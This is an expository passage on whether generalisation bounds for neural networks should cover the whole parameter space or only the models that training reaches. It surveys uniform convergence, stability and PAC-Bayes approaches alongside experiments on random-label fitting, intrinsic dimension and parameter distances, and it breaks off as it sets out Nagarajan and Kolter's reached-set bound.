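# Should generalisation theory cover every parameter setting, or only those that training reaches?

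## What uniform convergence is and which set of models it can cover

Generalisation theory is the study of how well a model that does well on its training examples will do on new ones. Its standard tool is uniform convergence, a guarantee that holds for every model in some set at once, and therefore for whichever one training produces. Theorists traditionally took the set to be every model that some setting of the parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, could produce. For modern neural networks that set is so large that the guarantee is useless, although the networks usually do well on new data. Many researchers concluded that the guarantee should cover only the models that training reaches. Others would drop the set and analyse the one trained model, or keep every model but give some more weight.

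### Training, risk and the generalisation gap

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. For example, a network might receive the pixels of a photograph and output "cat" or "not a cat". Training it requires n labelled photographs, drawn independently from the same source. A loss function scores each answer. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and every loss below lies between 0 and 1.

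Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts with random parameters. It computes how the average loss on the training examples would change if each parameter moved a little, shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses only a small batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation. In practice both methods use a smooth substitute for the error count, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the count unchanged and so doesn't show which way to move them.

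A model's empirical risk is its average loss on its training examples. Its population risk is its expected loss on a fresh example from the same source, and the generalisation gap is the population risk minus the empirical risk. A network that gets 1% of its training photographs wrong and would get 6% of new ones wrong has a gap of 0.05. *Discussion on generalization and margins* (Hsu, 2020) points out that researchers use "generalization error" for both the population risk and the gap. Uniform convergence limits the gap, though anyone who wants to use the model cares about the population risk.

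Most modern networks are overparameterised, which means they have more parameters than training examples. Fitting the data is then like solving a system with more unknowns than equations, so there are many solutions, and some merely memorise the examples. A model with zero training error is called an interpolator. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) lists the older ways to avoid bad interpolators: use fewer parameters, penalise large ones, or stop before the fit is perfect. But deep learning practitioners train enormous networks to zero error and keep training after that, sometimes with no explicit penalty, and the networks still generalise. The usual explanation is implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to pick some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, even when no explicit penalty favours them.

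### A bound for one model, and why it fails after training

Suppose someone picks a model h before seeing any data. Its losses on the n training examples are then n independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with the population risk as its mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how often such an average lands far below its mean. Write R(h) for the population risk and R̂(h) for the empirical risk:

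P( R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ). For δ = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the size of the training set in the image benchmark CIFAR-10, the bound is 0.007. Training error is therefore a very good estimate of error on new data for a model chosen without looking at the training data.

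Training chooses the model by looking at the data, which breaks the argument. For example, if ten photographs are labelled by coin flips and 1,024 models also answer by coin flips, any particular model gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, but the chance that at least one does is about 63%. A search for the best fit will therefore probably find a model with an empirical risk of 0 and a population risk of one half. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of the 1,024 models if it is fixed in advance, but not to a model chosen because it fits the data.

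Nagarajan's thesis describes the problem in terms of unlucky training sets. For every model there are some training sets on which it looks much better than it is. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that these are improbable but doesn't identify them. It therefore doesn't rule out a training method that, given any training set, outputs a model for which that set is unlucky.

One easy solution is to test the trained model on photographs that played no part in training. The model doesn't depend on these photographs, so the inequality applies again, and 10,000 of them are enough to estimate the population risk to within about 0.015. This is hard to improve on as a measurement, but Nagarajan's thesis objects that it explains nothing: the model does well on unseen data because it does well on unseen data. An explanation has to start from the information available to the training method, so it needs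 a bound computed from the training set.

### The simplest uniform bound

To get such a bound, fix a finite set H of models before drawing the data. For each model in H, the probability of an unlucky training set, one on which the gap reaches ε, is at most exp(−2nε²). The probability that the training set is unlucky for at least one model cannot exceed the sum of these probabilities, which is |H| exp(−2nε²), where |H| is the number of models. This step is the union bound. Set the sum equal to δ and solve for ε again. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

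R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The training sets on which at least one model in H violates the bound have total probability at most δ. On every other training set, the bound holds for all models in H, so it no longer matters how training picks its model, provided the model is in H.

The bound is one-sided, meaning that it limits only how much worse a model does on fresh data than on its training data. A two-sided bound also limits how much better it can do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the two-sided version, which replaces ln|H| with ln(2|H|). The extra ln 2 hardly changes the bound's value, but some proofs that uniform convergence fails apply only to two-sided bounds.

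A network on a computer can represent only finitely many models, even if its parameters are real-valued in theory, because the computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) point out in *Understanding Machine Learning*. A million parameters at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, which allows at most 2^32,000,000 different models. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million. Dividing by 2n = 100,000 and taking the square root gives a bound on the gap of about 14.9. Error rates can't exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing out. In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) call an error bound vacuous if it is above 100%, and tight if it is close to the true error. They also want a good bound to rise and fall with the true error when the data or the network changes, which a bound can fail to do even if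 it isn't vacuous.

A class of 2^1000 models, by contrast, gives a bound of about 0.08 with the same 50,000 examples, which is a useful guarantee. The bound can be this small for such a large class because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models, which is the number of bits needed to specify one of them. With 50,000 examples, the bound drops below 1 only for classes of fewer than about 144,000 bits, or some 4,500 parameters. Getting it down to 0.1 requires either limiting the model to about 45 parameters or keeping the million parameters and collecting 1.1 billion examples.

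Interpolators allow a sharper calculation. A model with population risk above ε gets all n training examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most exp(−εn). The same union bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolator in H has population risk at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n. This bound has no square root, so for 2^1000 models it improves from 0.08 to 0.014. For the million-parameter network it worsens from 14.9 to 444, because removing a square root makes a number above 1 larger.

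### Counting an infinite class

The union bound adds up every model's unlucky training sets separately, even though models that are nearly the same share nearly all of them. Covering numbers let us use this overlap. The covering number N(r) of a set of parameter settings is the smallest number of balls of radius r that together contain the set. Suppose that moving the parameters by a distance r changes the loss on any example by at most L·r, for some constant L. Then a model's gap differs from the gap at the centre of its ball by at most 2Lr, so we only need to apply the union bound to the centres. The result is the finite-class formula with N(r) in place of |H|, plus 2Lr. Comparing volumes shows that covering a ball of radius 1 in a million dimensions takes at least 10^1,000,000 balls of radius 0.1, which makes the bound at least 4.8. A curve of length 1,000 in the same space can be covered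 with at most 5,000 such balls, which makes the square-root term about 0.011. This difference explains much of the appeal of covering only the parameter settings that training reaches.

Rademacher complexity measures a class by its ability to match noise on the actual sample. Attach to each training example z_i a random sign σ_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability. Look for the model in H whose losses line up best with the signs, and average the result over all choices of signs:

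Rad(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σ_i ℓ(h, z_i) ]

With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of every model in H is at most 2·Rad(H) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ). The last term is about 0.02 for the numbers above. A class with one model has complexity 0, because a single list of losses has no systematic relation to random signs. A class that can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample has complexity one half, because for every choice of signs it contains a model that errs exactly where the sign is +1. The bound is then at least 1. Large networks are close to this second case, since gradient descent can fit them to randomly assigned labels.

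### Six things the guarantee could cover

Everything so far applies to any set of models chosen before seeing the data. The literature contains six candidates for what a guarantee should cover: the whole parameter space, a norm ball, the reached set, the visited set, the single trained model, and the whole space with its parameter settings weighted.

The default is to cover the whole parameter space, which has the drawback of producing the 14.9 above. Its one advantage is that the guarantee requires no knowledge of how training works, so it would hold whether the parameters were chosen by gradient descent, by random search, or by an adversary.

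A norm ball contains all parameter settings up to a certain size. Covering such a ball works well for linear classifiers, which take a weighted sum of the inputs and look at its sign. If the list of weights has length at most W and every input has length at most B, the Rademacher complexity of the weighted sums is at most WB/√n, which does not depend on the number of parameters. With WB = 10 and n = 50,000 examples, this bound is 0.045, even for a classifier with infinitely many weights. For deep networks, Nagarajan's thesis gives a hypothetical case in which experiments show that SGD always leaves each layer with a spectral norm (the most by which the layer can stretch an input) of at most 10. A theorist can then cover only the networks with that property. This ball is easy to describe, but it also contains a great many networks that training would never output. The standard bounds also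 multiply the layers' norms, so five layers at the limit already contribute a factor of 100,000.

The reached set consists of all final models that a training method outputs across typical training sets from one data source. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) give a precise version in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They fix the method's own randomness, such as the initial parameters, choose a collection of training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ, and gather the models that the method outputs on them. Their bound is the largest absolute difference between the population risk of any gathered model and its empirical risk on any training set in the collection, with the collection chosen to make this number as small as possible. Each model is therefore evaluated on every training set in the collection, not just the one that produced it. A smaller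 set of models would not be enough, because it would not cover the trained model when training produces one of the typical outputs it leaves out.

The word "typical" matters in this definition because an unusual training set can send gradient descent almost anywhere. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) separates the models that an algorithm could learn from those that it is likely to learn, and proposes keeping only models above some threshold of likelihood. The reached set excludes unusual cases by leaving out a fraction δ of the training sets. Because this set does not depend on which training set is drawn, it counts as chosen in advance, and the theory above applies to it unchanged.

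The visited set contains the parameter settings that training passes through on one particular training set, so it depends on the draw. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) reviews work that bounds the largest gap over this set. The set visited in one run can be far smaller than the set of endpoints of all possible runs. But choosing a set after seeing the data brings back the problem with the 1,024 coin-flipping models. Without a correction, one could shrink the set to the final model alone and claim the 0.007 that holds only for models fixed in advance. Bounds over the visited set therefore need a correction, typically an information term that grows with how strongly the set depends on the training data.

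A guarantee that covers only the trained model does not use a set of models at all. The main tool is algorithmic stability, which means that replacing one training example changes the trained model's losses only slightly. In the strictest version, uniform stability, a method is β-stable if, for any two training sets that differ in one example, the losses of the two resulting models differ by at most β on every test example. Zhao relates stability to generalisation by replacing one training example with a new one and retraining. The retrained model has not seen the removed example, so the change in loss on that example is the benefit of having trained on it. Averaged over all examples and all draws of the data, this benefit equals the expected generalisation gap, so a β-stable method has an expected gap of at most β. For guarantees that hold with high probability, Zhao cites a bound by Feldman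 and Vondrák of the order of β·ln n·ln(n/δ) + √( ln(1/δ)/n ), which is useful when β is around 1/n.

Uniform stability is hard for interpolators to satisfy. If a method fits every training set perfectly, including mislabelled ones, then changing only one photograph's label in the training set, from "cat" to "not a cat", makes the trained model give the opposite answer on that photograph. Its loss on the original example rises from 0 to 1, so β is 1, the worst possible value, however well the method does on real data. Weaker versions of stability, which average over data from the source, avoid this problem but give weaker guarantees.

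The remaining option is to cover the whole space but treat its models unequally. The union bound above divided the failure probability δ evenly among the models, but the shares can be unequal as long as they are fixed before seeing the data. Models with a larger share get a tighter guarantee, and the others get a looser one. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to random choices of models. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for this approach under the name of soft inductive biases. Wilson would keep a flexible, unrestricted space of models, with a soft preference for the simpler ones among those that fit the data.

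### The argument for a smaller set

The case for restriction in Nagarajan's thesis and the paper with Kolter can be put as a chain of five steps.

1. A uniform bound over a set applies to the trained model whenever the trained model belongs to the set. The other members contribute nothing to the conclusion.
2. Over the whole parameter space of an overparameterised network, the bound is vacuous.
3. On data from a given source, a given training method outputs only a small part of that space.
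4. Removing models from a set can never increase the largest gap in it. The worst case over the reached set is therefore no worse than the worst case over the whole space, and it may be far better.
5. So a bound over the reached set, or over a slightly larger set that is easier to describe, will be tight, and it will be possible to prove it.

The first and fourth steps are matters of logic. The second follows from the counts above and the ability of large networks to fit random labels, and the third has to be tested by experiment. The conclusion goes beyond these steps, because a smaller set does not guarantee that the bound will be tight or that anyone can prove it.

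Removing models from the set does not guarantee a tight bound. The worst case cannot get worse, but a vacuous bound may stay vacuous. A set that is thin in parameter space can also still be complex. Zhao gives the example of classifiers that output the sign of sin(ax), where x is a number and a is the only parameter. The parameter space is only a line, yet for suitably chosen values of x, some value of a produces each possible labelling, because the wave can oscillate as fast as necessary. The covering argument does not apply, since a tiny change in a can flip the answer and no constant L exists. The bound depends on how many different patterns of error the models in the set can produce, which the share of parameter space they occupy does not determine.

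It is also hard to prove which models training reaches. Nobody can write down a formula for where gradient descent ends up in a deep network, so, according to Nagarajan's thesis, the only viable course is to run the training and examine the result. A researcher might train a few hundred networks and find that all of them have small norms. This is evidence about the reached set, but the theorem needs the property to hold for nearly every training set that could be drawn from the source. A theorist can instead use a larger set that is easier to describe, such as a norm ball, but it may include the bad models that the restriction was supposed to remove.

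Label noise further limits uniform convergence, whichever set of models one chooses. Suppose the source flips 10% of its yes/no labels at random. No model can then have a population risk below 0.1, and an interpolator has an empirical risk of 0, so its gap is at least 0.1 no matter how much data there is. Any valid uniform bound that covers the interpolator must therefore be at least 0.1. Hsu makes this point about a nearest-neighbour method that fits its training data perfectly and still approaches the lowest achievable risk as the data grow. Uniform convergence cannot show that the method's risk gets this low. When empirical risk is always zero, Hsu suggests that one should "maybe look elsewhere" and study the training method's bias directly.

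Researchers dispute how much of the argument survives. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed cases in which every model in the reached set generalises well, yet the two-sided bound over that set is nearly vacuous. Leroux and colleagues take this to mean that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning. The theorem doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because it concerns particular examples, and Nagarajan and Kolter themselves allow that uniform convergence may still work when training includes an explicit penalty on the parameters. The survey itself claims that restricting attention to the visited set restores non-vacuous guarantees. Both results could be right, because only the reached set is fixed before the data arrive.

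## Experiments on how large the whole space is and how little of it training uses

Counting parameters gives a vacuous bound for large networks, but a bound can be loose even when every model in the set generalises well. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed by experiment that the networks are flexible enough to make any bound over the whole space vacuous. Later researchers measured how much of the space training uses. Their results are harder to interpret, because "small" can mean few dimensions, a short distance or few distinct functions, and these measures can disagree. A straight line has one dimension however long it is, and swapping two hidden units along with their connections can move the parameters a long way without changing the function.

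### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers first on the true labels and then on a copy of the data with random labels. They kept the architecture, the optimiser and its settings the same. Random labels have no relation to the images, so no classifier can do better than guessing on new images. The researchers therefore expected training to fail or slow down badly.

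Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The networks included multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, and small versions of AlexNet and Inception, two convolutional networks, which apply the same filters all over an image. The results below are for training without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large parameters).

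| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

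All five networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Inception's generalisation gap was therefore about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones, even though its training error was zero in both cases. Training on random labels took longer, but only by what the paper calls "a small constant factor".

In separate experiments, the researchers also randomised only some of the labels, shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, shuffled each image's pixels differently, and replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The networks still fitted the training data. As the share of random labels grew, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily towards 90%. Networks started to fit random pixels sooner than random labels, possibly because noise images differ from one another more than photographs of the same kind of object do.

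A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels on ImageNet (about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes) without retuning. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about chance level. With weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), it still fitted 91.18%. But AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on CIFAR-10's random labels, so an explicit penalty can sometimes prevent memorisation.

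Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can give any n distinct inputs, each a list of d numbers, any labels. The proof projects the inputs onto a line so that they all land at different points. Each input gets a hidden unit with a threshold just below that input's position, and the unit outputs the amount by which a projection exceeds its threshold. The lowest input activates only the first unit, the next one activates the first two, and so on. The output weights can therefore be set one at a time, each fitting one more input without changing the outputs for the earlier ones. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, this construction needs 102,352 weights, and the small Inception network has sixteen times as many. But the proof builds a special, very wide network, so it doesn't show that the networks in the table can fit every labelling, and the evidence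 for those networks comes from the experiment.

### What the random labels rule out

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, on average. Each random labelling is in effect one of the cases being averaged, so if a network keeps fitting them, its class must have a complexity close to the maximum. A bound that depends only on the class of models therefore cannot be useful.

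The bound fails on real data because of models that get the training photographs right and most others wrong. A network that has memorised random labels is not one of these. Judged by the true labels, it gets about 90% of both the training photographs and new ones wrong, so the gap between its training and test error is near zero. But the ability to fit arbitrary labels strongly suggests that the harmful models exist, since one could train a network on the real examples together with a larger number of wrongly labelled ones. Researchers have since used real data to produce models that fit the training data but generalise badly, by giving SGD a deliberately bad starting point.

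The experiment also shows that SGD is not confined to the simple models in the parameter space, since the same SGD, with the same settings, reached a memorising solution when the labels were random. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if the models SGD can output formed a simple class, the gap between training and test error would be small. The unavoidable errors on random labels would then have appeared in training as well, but they did not.

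So restricting the guarantee to "models that SGD can find" is not enough. On a fixed set of images, SGD can find a model that fits practically every random labelling anyone has tried, which makes this collection about as rich as the whole class. A useful restriction has to depend on the data as well as the training method. The reached set does, because its definition fixes a data source. The reached set for correctly labelled photographs therefore excludes models that SGD outputs only on random labels. Zhang and colleagues make a similar objection to uniform stability, which does not depend on the labels and so has the same value whether they are random or correct.

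The random-label test is therefore a good check on any claim that training uses only a small part of the space. If a measure of that part's size is the same for networks trained on real and random labels, it can't explain why only the networks trained on real labels generalise.

### Few directions at each step

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and could in principle point anywhere in the space. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that it soon lies mostly in a subspace of very few dimensions. They compared it with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. In a problem with k classes, the loss curves far more sharply along about k of these directions than along the rest. The researchers trained a fully connected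 network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The share of the gradient's squared length lying in the top ten directions started small and quickly rose to nearly 1. The subspace they span also changed little over hundreds of steps.

"Small" here means that the subspace has few dimensions at each step. A whole run can cover more dimensions because the subspace can drift. The concentration also fails the random-label test, because networks that memorise random labels have concentrated gradients too. Gur-Ari and colleagues used a measure that needs less computation, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the product of the Hessian and the gradient, which is large when the gradient lies in the top directions. For fully connected networks on MNIST, it was about 0.96 with the true labels and 0.86 with random labels. By their rough estimate,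 a vector drawn at random from the top subspace would score 0.87.

Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning might happen mostly inside this subspace. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) repeated an earlier test of that idea on a small version of CIFAR-10. The test first trains a network normally and then deletes part of every later update. The training loss stopped falling when the updates kept only their component in the top directions, often called the dominant subspace, but it fell just as it did under ordinary SGD when they kept only the rest, called the bulk, even though this discards most of the gradient.

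The two-parameter loss ½(2500x² + y²) shows how this can happen. It forms a valley with steep walls in the x direction and a gentle slope along y. At x = 0.004 and y = 1 the gradient is (10, 1), so 99% of its squared length points along x. But x accounts for only 0.02 of the total loss of 0.52, so a method that moves only along x can remove at most 0.02, while one that moves only along y can remove 0.5. The noise in SGD's small batches keeps pushing x slightly off the valley floor, and the steep walls turn each small displacement into a large gradient.

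Later experiments agree with this picture. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the two components of the update separately. Changing the bulk component strongly affected training speed, while changing the dominant one mainly affected stability. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same division when several machines train copies of a network and periodically combine them. Keeping only the dominant part of the combined update made the loss stall or diverge. The dominant directions still matter. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, training that left them out from the start often diverged at larger learning rates. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that they determine how sharply curved the loss becomes along the path but do little to reduce the loss itself.

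This is a problem for a generalisation bound, because the directions that matter are the numerous ones. Removing ten directions from the small Inception network's parameter space still leaves 1,649,392.

Training may still need only a small part of the bulk. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) measured how small changes to the initial parameters affect the final ones, in order to find the directions that matter. It uses "bulk" differently, to mean the directions in which training leaves such a change almost unaltered. Training restricted to these bulk directions made no progress unless it had about 4,000 of them, while about 300 of the directions in which training shrinks an initial change were enough. But finding those directions requires training the network first, so the subspace depends on the training data.

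### Few dimensions over a whole run

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, avoided that dependence by choosing the subspace at random before training. For a network with D parameters, they fixed a random starting point θ₀ and a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and set the parameters to

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Training adjusts only z, a list of d numbers. The researchers increased d until the network reached 90% of the accuracy that ordinary training achieves, and called that value of d the intrinsic dimension. For random labels they used training accuracy instead, because accuracy on new data never rises above chance.

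A uniform bound applies to a random subspace that is fixed in advance. The last column below shows the bounds that the finite-class formula gives at 32 bits for each of the d numbers, using 50,000 training examples for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1.28 million for ImageNet.

| Data and network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 199,210 | 750 | 0.41 |
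| MNIST, convolutional | 44,426 | 290 | 0.25 |
| MNIST with shuffled pixels, convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 | 0.56 |
| MNIST with random labels, fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet, convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 | over 2 |

Counting all 199,210 parameters of the first network would give a bound of 6.6, so the restriction turns a vacuous guarantee into a weak but real one. Unlike the concentration of gradients, intrinsic dimension also passes the random-label test. The larger network in the fourth row needs about 750 dimensions for the real labels and 190,000 for random ones. The theory requires such a difference, because fitting 90% of random labels produces a gap of about 0.8, and under the formula, a gap that large is possible only in a subspace of at least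 about 2,900 dimensions. On harder data the bound soon becomes useless again, even if the network only has to reach 90% of ordinary accuracy. Fully matching a well-tuned network can take nearly as many dimensions as the network has parameters.

These numbers are little guide to where ordinary training goes, because it is free to reach any good solution along any path. They do suggest that good solutions are plentiful. In three-dimensional space, a random line will usually miss another line but hit a plane. More generally, in a space of D dimensions, a random flat subspace of d dimensions meets a flat set of solutions of dimension s only if d + s is at least D. Li and colleagues give an example with 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, where the only requirement is that each group has the right sum. These ten constraints leave 990 dimensions of solutions, so a random subspace of ten dimensions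 meets one. An intrinsic dimension of 750 therefore suggests that the good solutions for that MNIST network fill about 198,460 dimensions. Across 20 networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, the intrinsic dimension differed by a factor of only 1.33, so almost every added parameter added a dimension of solutions.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that dimension estimates made by training in a subspace depend on the optimiser and the chosen tolerance, so they differ from the true dimension of the solution set. *Improving Neural Network Training in Low Dimensional Random Bases* (Gressmann, Eaton-Rosen and Luschi, 2020) found that keeping one random subspace throughout training hurts performance, and that drawing a new one at each step works much better. The guarantee in the table does not hold for that variant, because a run that changes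 subspace at every step can end up far outside all the subspaces it used.

A subspace chosen by looking at a training run can be much smaller. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) saved the parameters of a small residual network after each of 30 passes through CIFAR-10 and extracted the 15 directions that best described the path. Training again within those 15 dimensions matched or beat ordinary SGD, which averaged 83.84% test accuracy. It also beat the original network's accuracy after the 30 passes, so the subspace contained better solutions than the first run had found by then. But this subspace depends on the training data, so a bound over it needs a correction, as a bound over the visited set does. Some theorems about visited sets instead measure the path by its fractal dimension, which need not be a whole number.

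A path's low dimension can also reveal very little about training. Thirty saved points span at most 29 dimensions around their average, whatever training does. Even a long random walk in a space of very many dimensions has about 96% of its variance in its first 15 principal components, because each position is close to the one before. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) compared optimisation paths with random walks for a different problem, compressing text into a language model's input vectors. In models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, the paths needed 82% to 89% as many dimensions as random walks with steps of the same size, which is a small difference. At larger scale, the real path spanned more dimensions than the random one. The set of valid solutions was wide and high-dimensional throughout, though each path covered only a small part of it.

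The most extreme results for language models come from fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reviews this work. Aghajanyan and colleagues found in 2020 that fine-tuning often succeeds in a small random subspace, and Morris and colleagues showed in 2026 that a model can learn mathematical reasoning tasks by updating only 13 parameters. Thirteen 32-bit numbers hold 416 bits, so with 10,000 fine-tuning examples the finite-class formula would limit the gap to 0.12, provided that those examples played no part in training the original model or choosing the 13 parameters. This guarantee does not cover the original training, during which the model acquired most of its abilities.

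### Few distinct functions

Two networks can have very different parameters and still make the same predictions. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues therefore compared networks by their outputs. They recorded the probability that each network gives to each of the ten classes on each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Nine of the ten probabilities determine the last, so each network is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. This let them compare architectures whose parameters don't correspond to each other.

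Researchers trained 2,296 network configurations, which differed in architecture, size, optimiser, regularisation, data augmentation and random starting point. They saved each one about 70 times during training, which produced 151,407 models. They then looked for a few coordinates that preserve the distances between all pairs of models. Three coordinates captured 76% of this structure on the training images and 63% on the test images, while 50 coordinates captured 98% and 95%. Architecture affected a network's path the most, far more than the optimiser or regularisation did. Larger residual networks followed almost the same path as smaller ones but moved along it faster.

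Here "small" means few distinct functions, and the parameters did not show the same pattern. Mao and colleagues found that the parameters of networks differing only in their random starting point do not share a low-dimensional linear subspace. The share of variance in the leading directions fell in proportion to the number of starting points, as expected if each start added its own directions.

Part of the result follows from the set-up. Almost every network starts out giving roughly equal probability to all classes, and almost every one ends up classifying nearly all the training images correctly, so the paths start and end in similar places. Mao and colleagues name the shared starting point and the structure of typical data as likely causes. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the data a larger role. It notes that linear networks, which can be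 analysed exactly, follow similar paths, and argues that the low dimension comes from the task, not from a lack of flexibility in the networks. This agrees with the random-label experiment, in which the same networks behaved very differently once the labels changed.

These measurements still don't show that the reached set is small in the sense a bound needs. All the CIFAR-10 networks learned from the same 50,000 images, but the reached set contains the outputs for many different training sets. The percentages also describe typical distances between models, while a uniform bound depends on the worst model in the set. And networks that make similar predictions on the training images can generalise very differently. The median test error was 9.6% for the large residual network and 39.7% for the fully connected one. More encouragingly, networks with the same architecture made similar predictions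 on the test images, which is consistent with each architecture having its own small reached set.

There is some similar evidence for language models. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the training paths of Pythia models, a family of open language models in several sizes, using the probabilities they assign to text. The paths for different sizes overlapped in the leading principal components and differed in the lower ones, which behaved more like noise.

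### Distance from the starting point

The remaining possibility is that training stays close to where it starts, in which case a theory could cover only a ball around the initial parameters. Linear models give some support for this. Zhang and colleagues note that when SGD starts from zero and fits the data perfectly, it often ends at the solution with the smallest norm, which is the one nearest the start. But a shorter distance did not mean better generalisation. On MNIST, the smallest-norm solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%.

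Nagarajan and Kolter asked how the distance changes as the training set grows. They trained fully connected networks of depth five, with 1,024 units per layer, on m MNIST images, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and one image per step. Training stopped once the network classified 99% of the training images correctly with a margin of at least 10. The margin is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. The comparison needs a common stopping rule because the usual classification loss never quite reaches zero and the parameters can keep growing.

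As the number of training images, m, increased, test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, but the distance from the starting point grew at least as fast as m^0.4. With ten times as many images, the error would fall to about 37% of its earlier value and the distance would grow at least 2.5-fold. The product of the layers' spectral norms grew in proportion to m.

Centring the ball somewhere other than the initial parameters would not help. Nagarajan and Kolter trained from the same initial parameters on two separately drawn training sets and measured the distance between the results, which is a lower limit on the width of the set that training reaches from those parameters. This distance grew with m in much the same way as the distance from the initial parameters. Even two runs on the same images in a different order ended up further apart as m increased, which suggests that much of the distance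 comes from noise in the updates.

The set of parameter settings that training reaches is therefore wide, and it gets wider as the networks get better. The solutions in it are related, however. Nagarajan and Kolter tested networks along the straight line between the parameters learned from two different training sets, and all of them had the same test error as the networks at the two ends.

The growing norms weaken published guarantees. Nagarajan and Kolter evaluated two bounds, one by Bartlett and colleagues and one by Neyshabur and colleagues, which multiply the product of spectral norms by a measure of distance from initialisation and divide by the margin and √m. The norms grew faster than √m, and both bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At that rate, ten times as much data would make them nearly five times worse. Using the median margin on the training set instead of a margin of 10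 slowed the growth to about m^0.48. The distances also kept growing when the researchers switched to squared error, a loss that the network can minimise without its parameters growing forever.

The results depend heavily on batch size. With 32 images per step, the bounds fell as m^−0.23, where m is the number of training images, while test error fell faster, as m^−0.44. With m fixed at 16,384, going from small to large batches reduced the bounds by a factor of about 100, while test error rose slightly. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that larger batches help the bounds because they make the updates less noisy. Shallower networks also gave better results. With a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, the norm-based part of the bounds stayed almost constant as m grew. So the bounds do not always grow with m, but they did not fall as fast as test error in any of these settings.

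These experiments are evidence against using balls around the starting point, or particular products of norms, to describe the parameter settings that training reaches. They do not settle whether a better description would give a tight bound, so Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed examples in which they could analyse the reached set itself.

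## Proofs that a bound over the reached set can still fail

In Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, the two-sided bound over the reached set fails because each model does well on new data but gets one particular, very improbable dataset entirely wrong. Critics replied that this failure is harmless, since nobody minds if a model does better on new data than on some sample. The dispute is about what a uniform bound is for and whether theorists know how to prove one-sided bounds.

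### The tightest bound over the reached set

Let m be the number of training examples. With the training method's own randomness fixed, each training set T produces exactly one model, h_T. As before, R(h) is a model's population risk, and R̂_S(h) is its average loss on a dataset S. For a collection C of training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ, Nagarajan and Kolter's bound is then

B(C) = max over S and T in C of | R(h_T) − R̂_S(h_T) |

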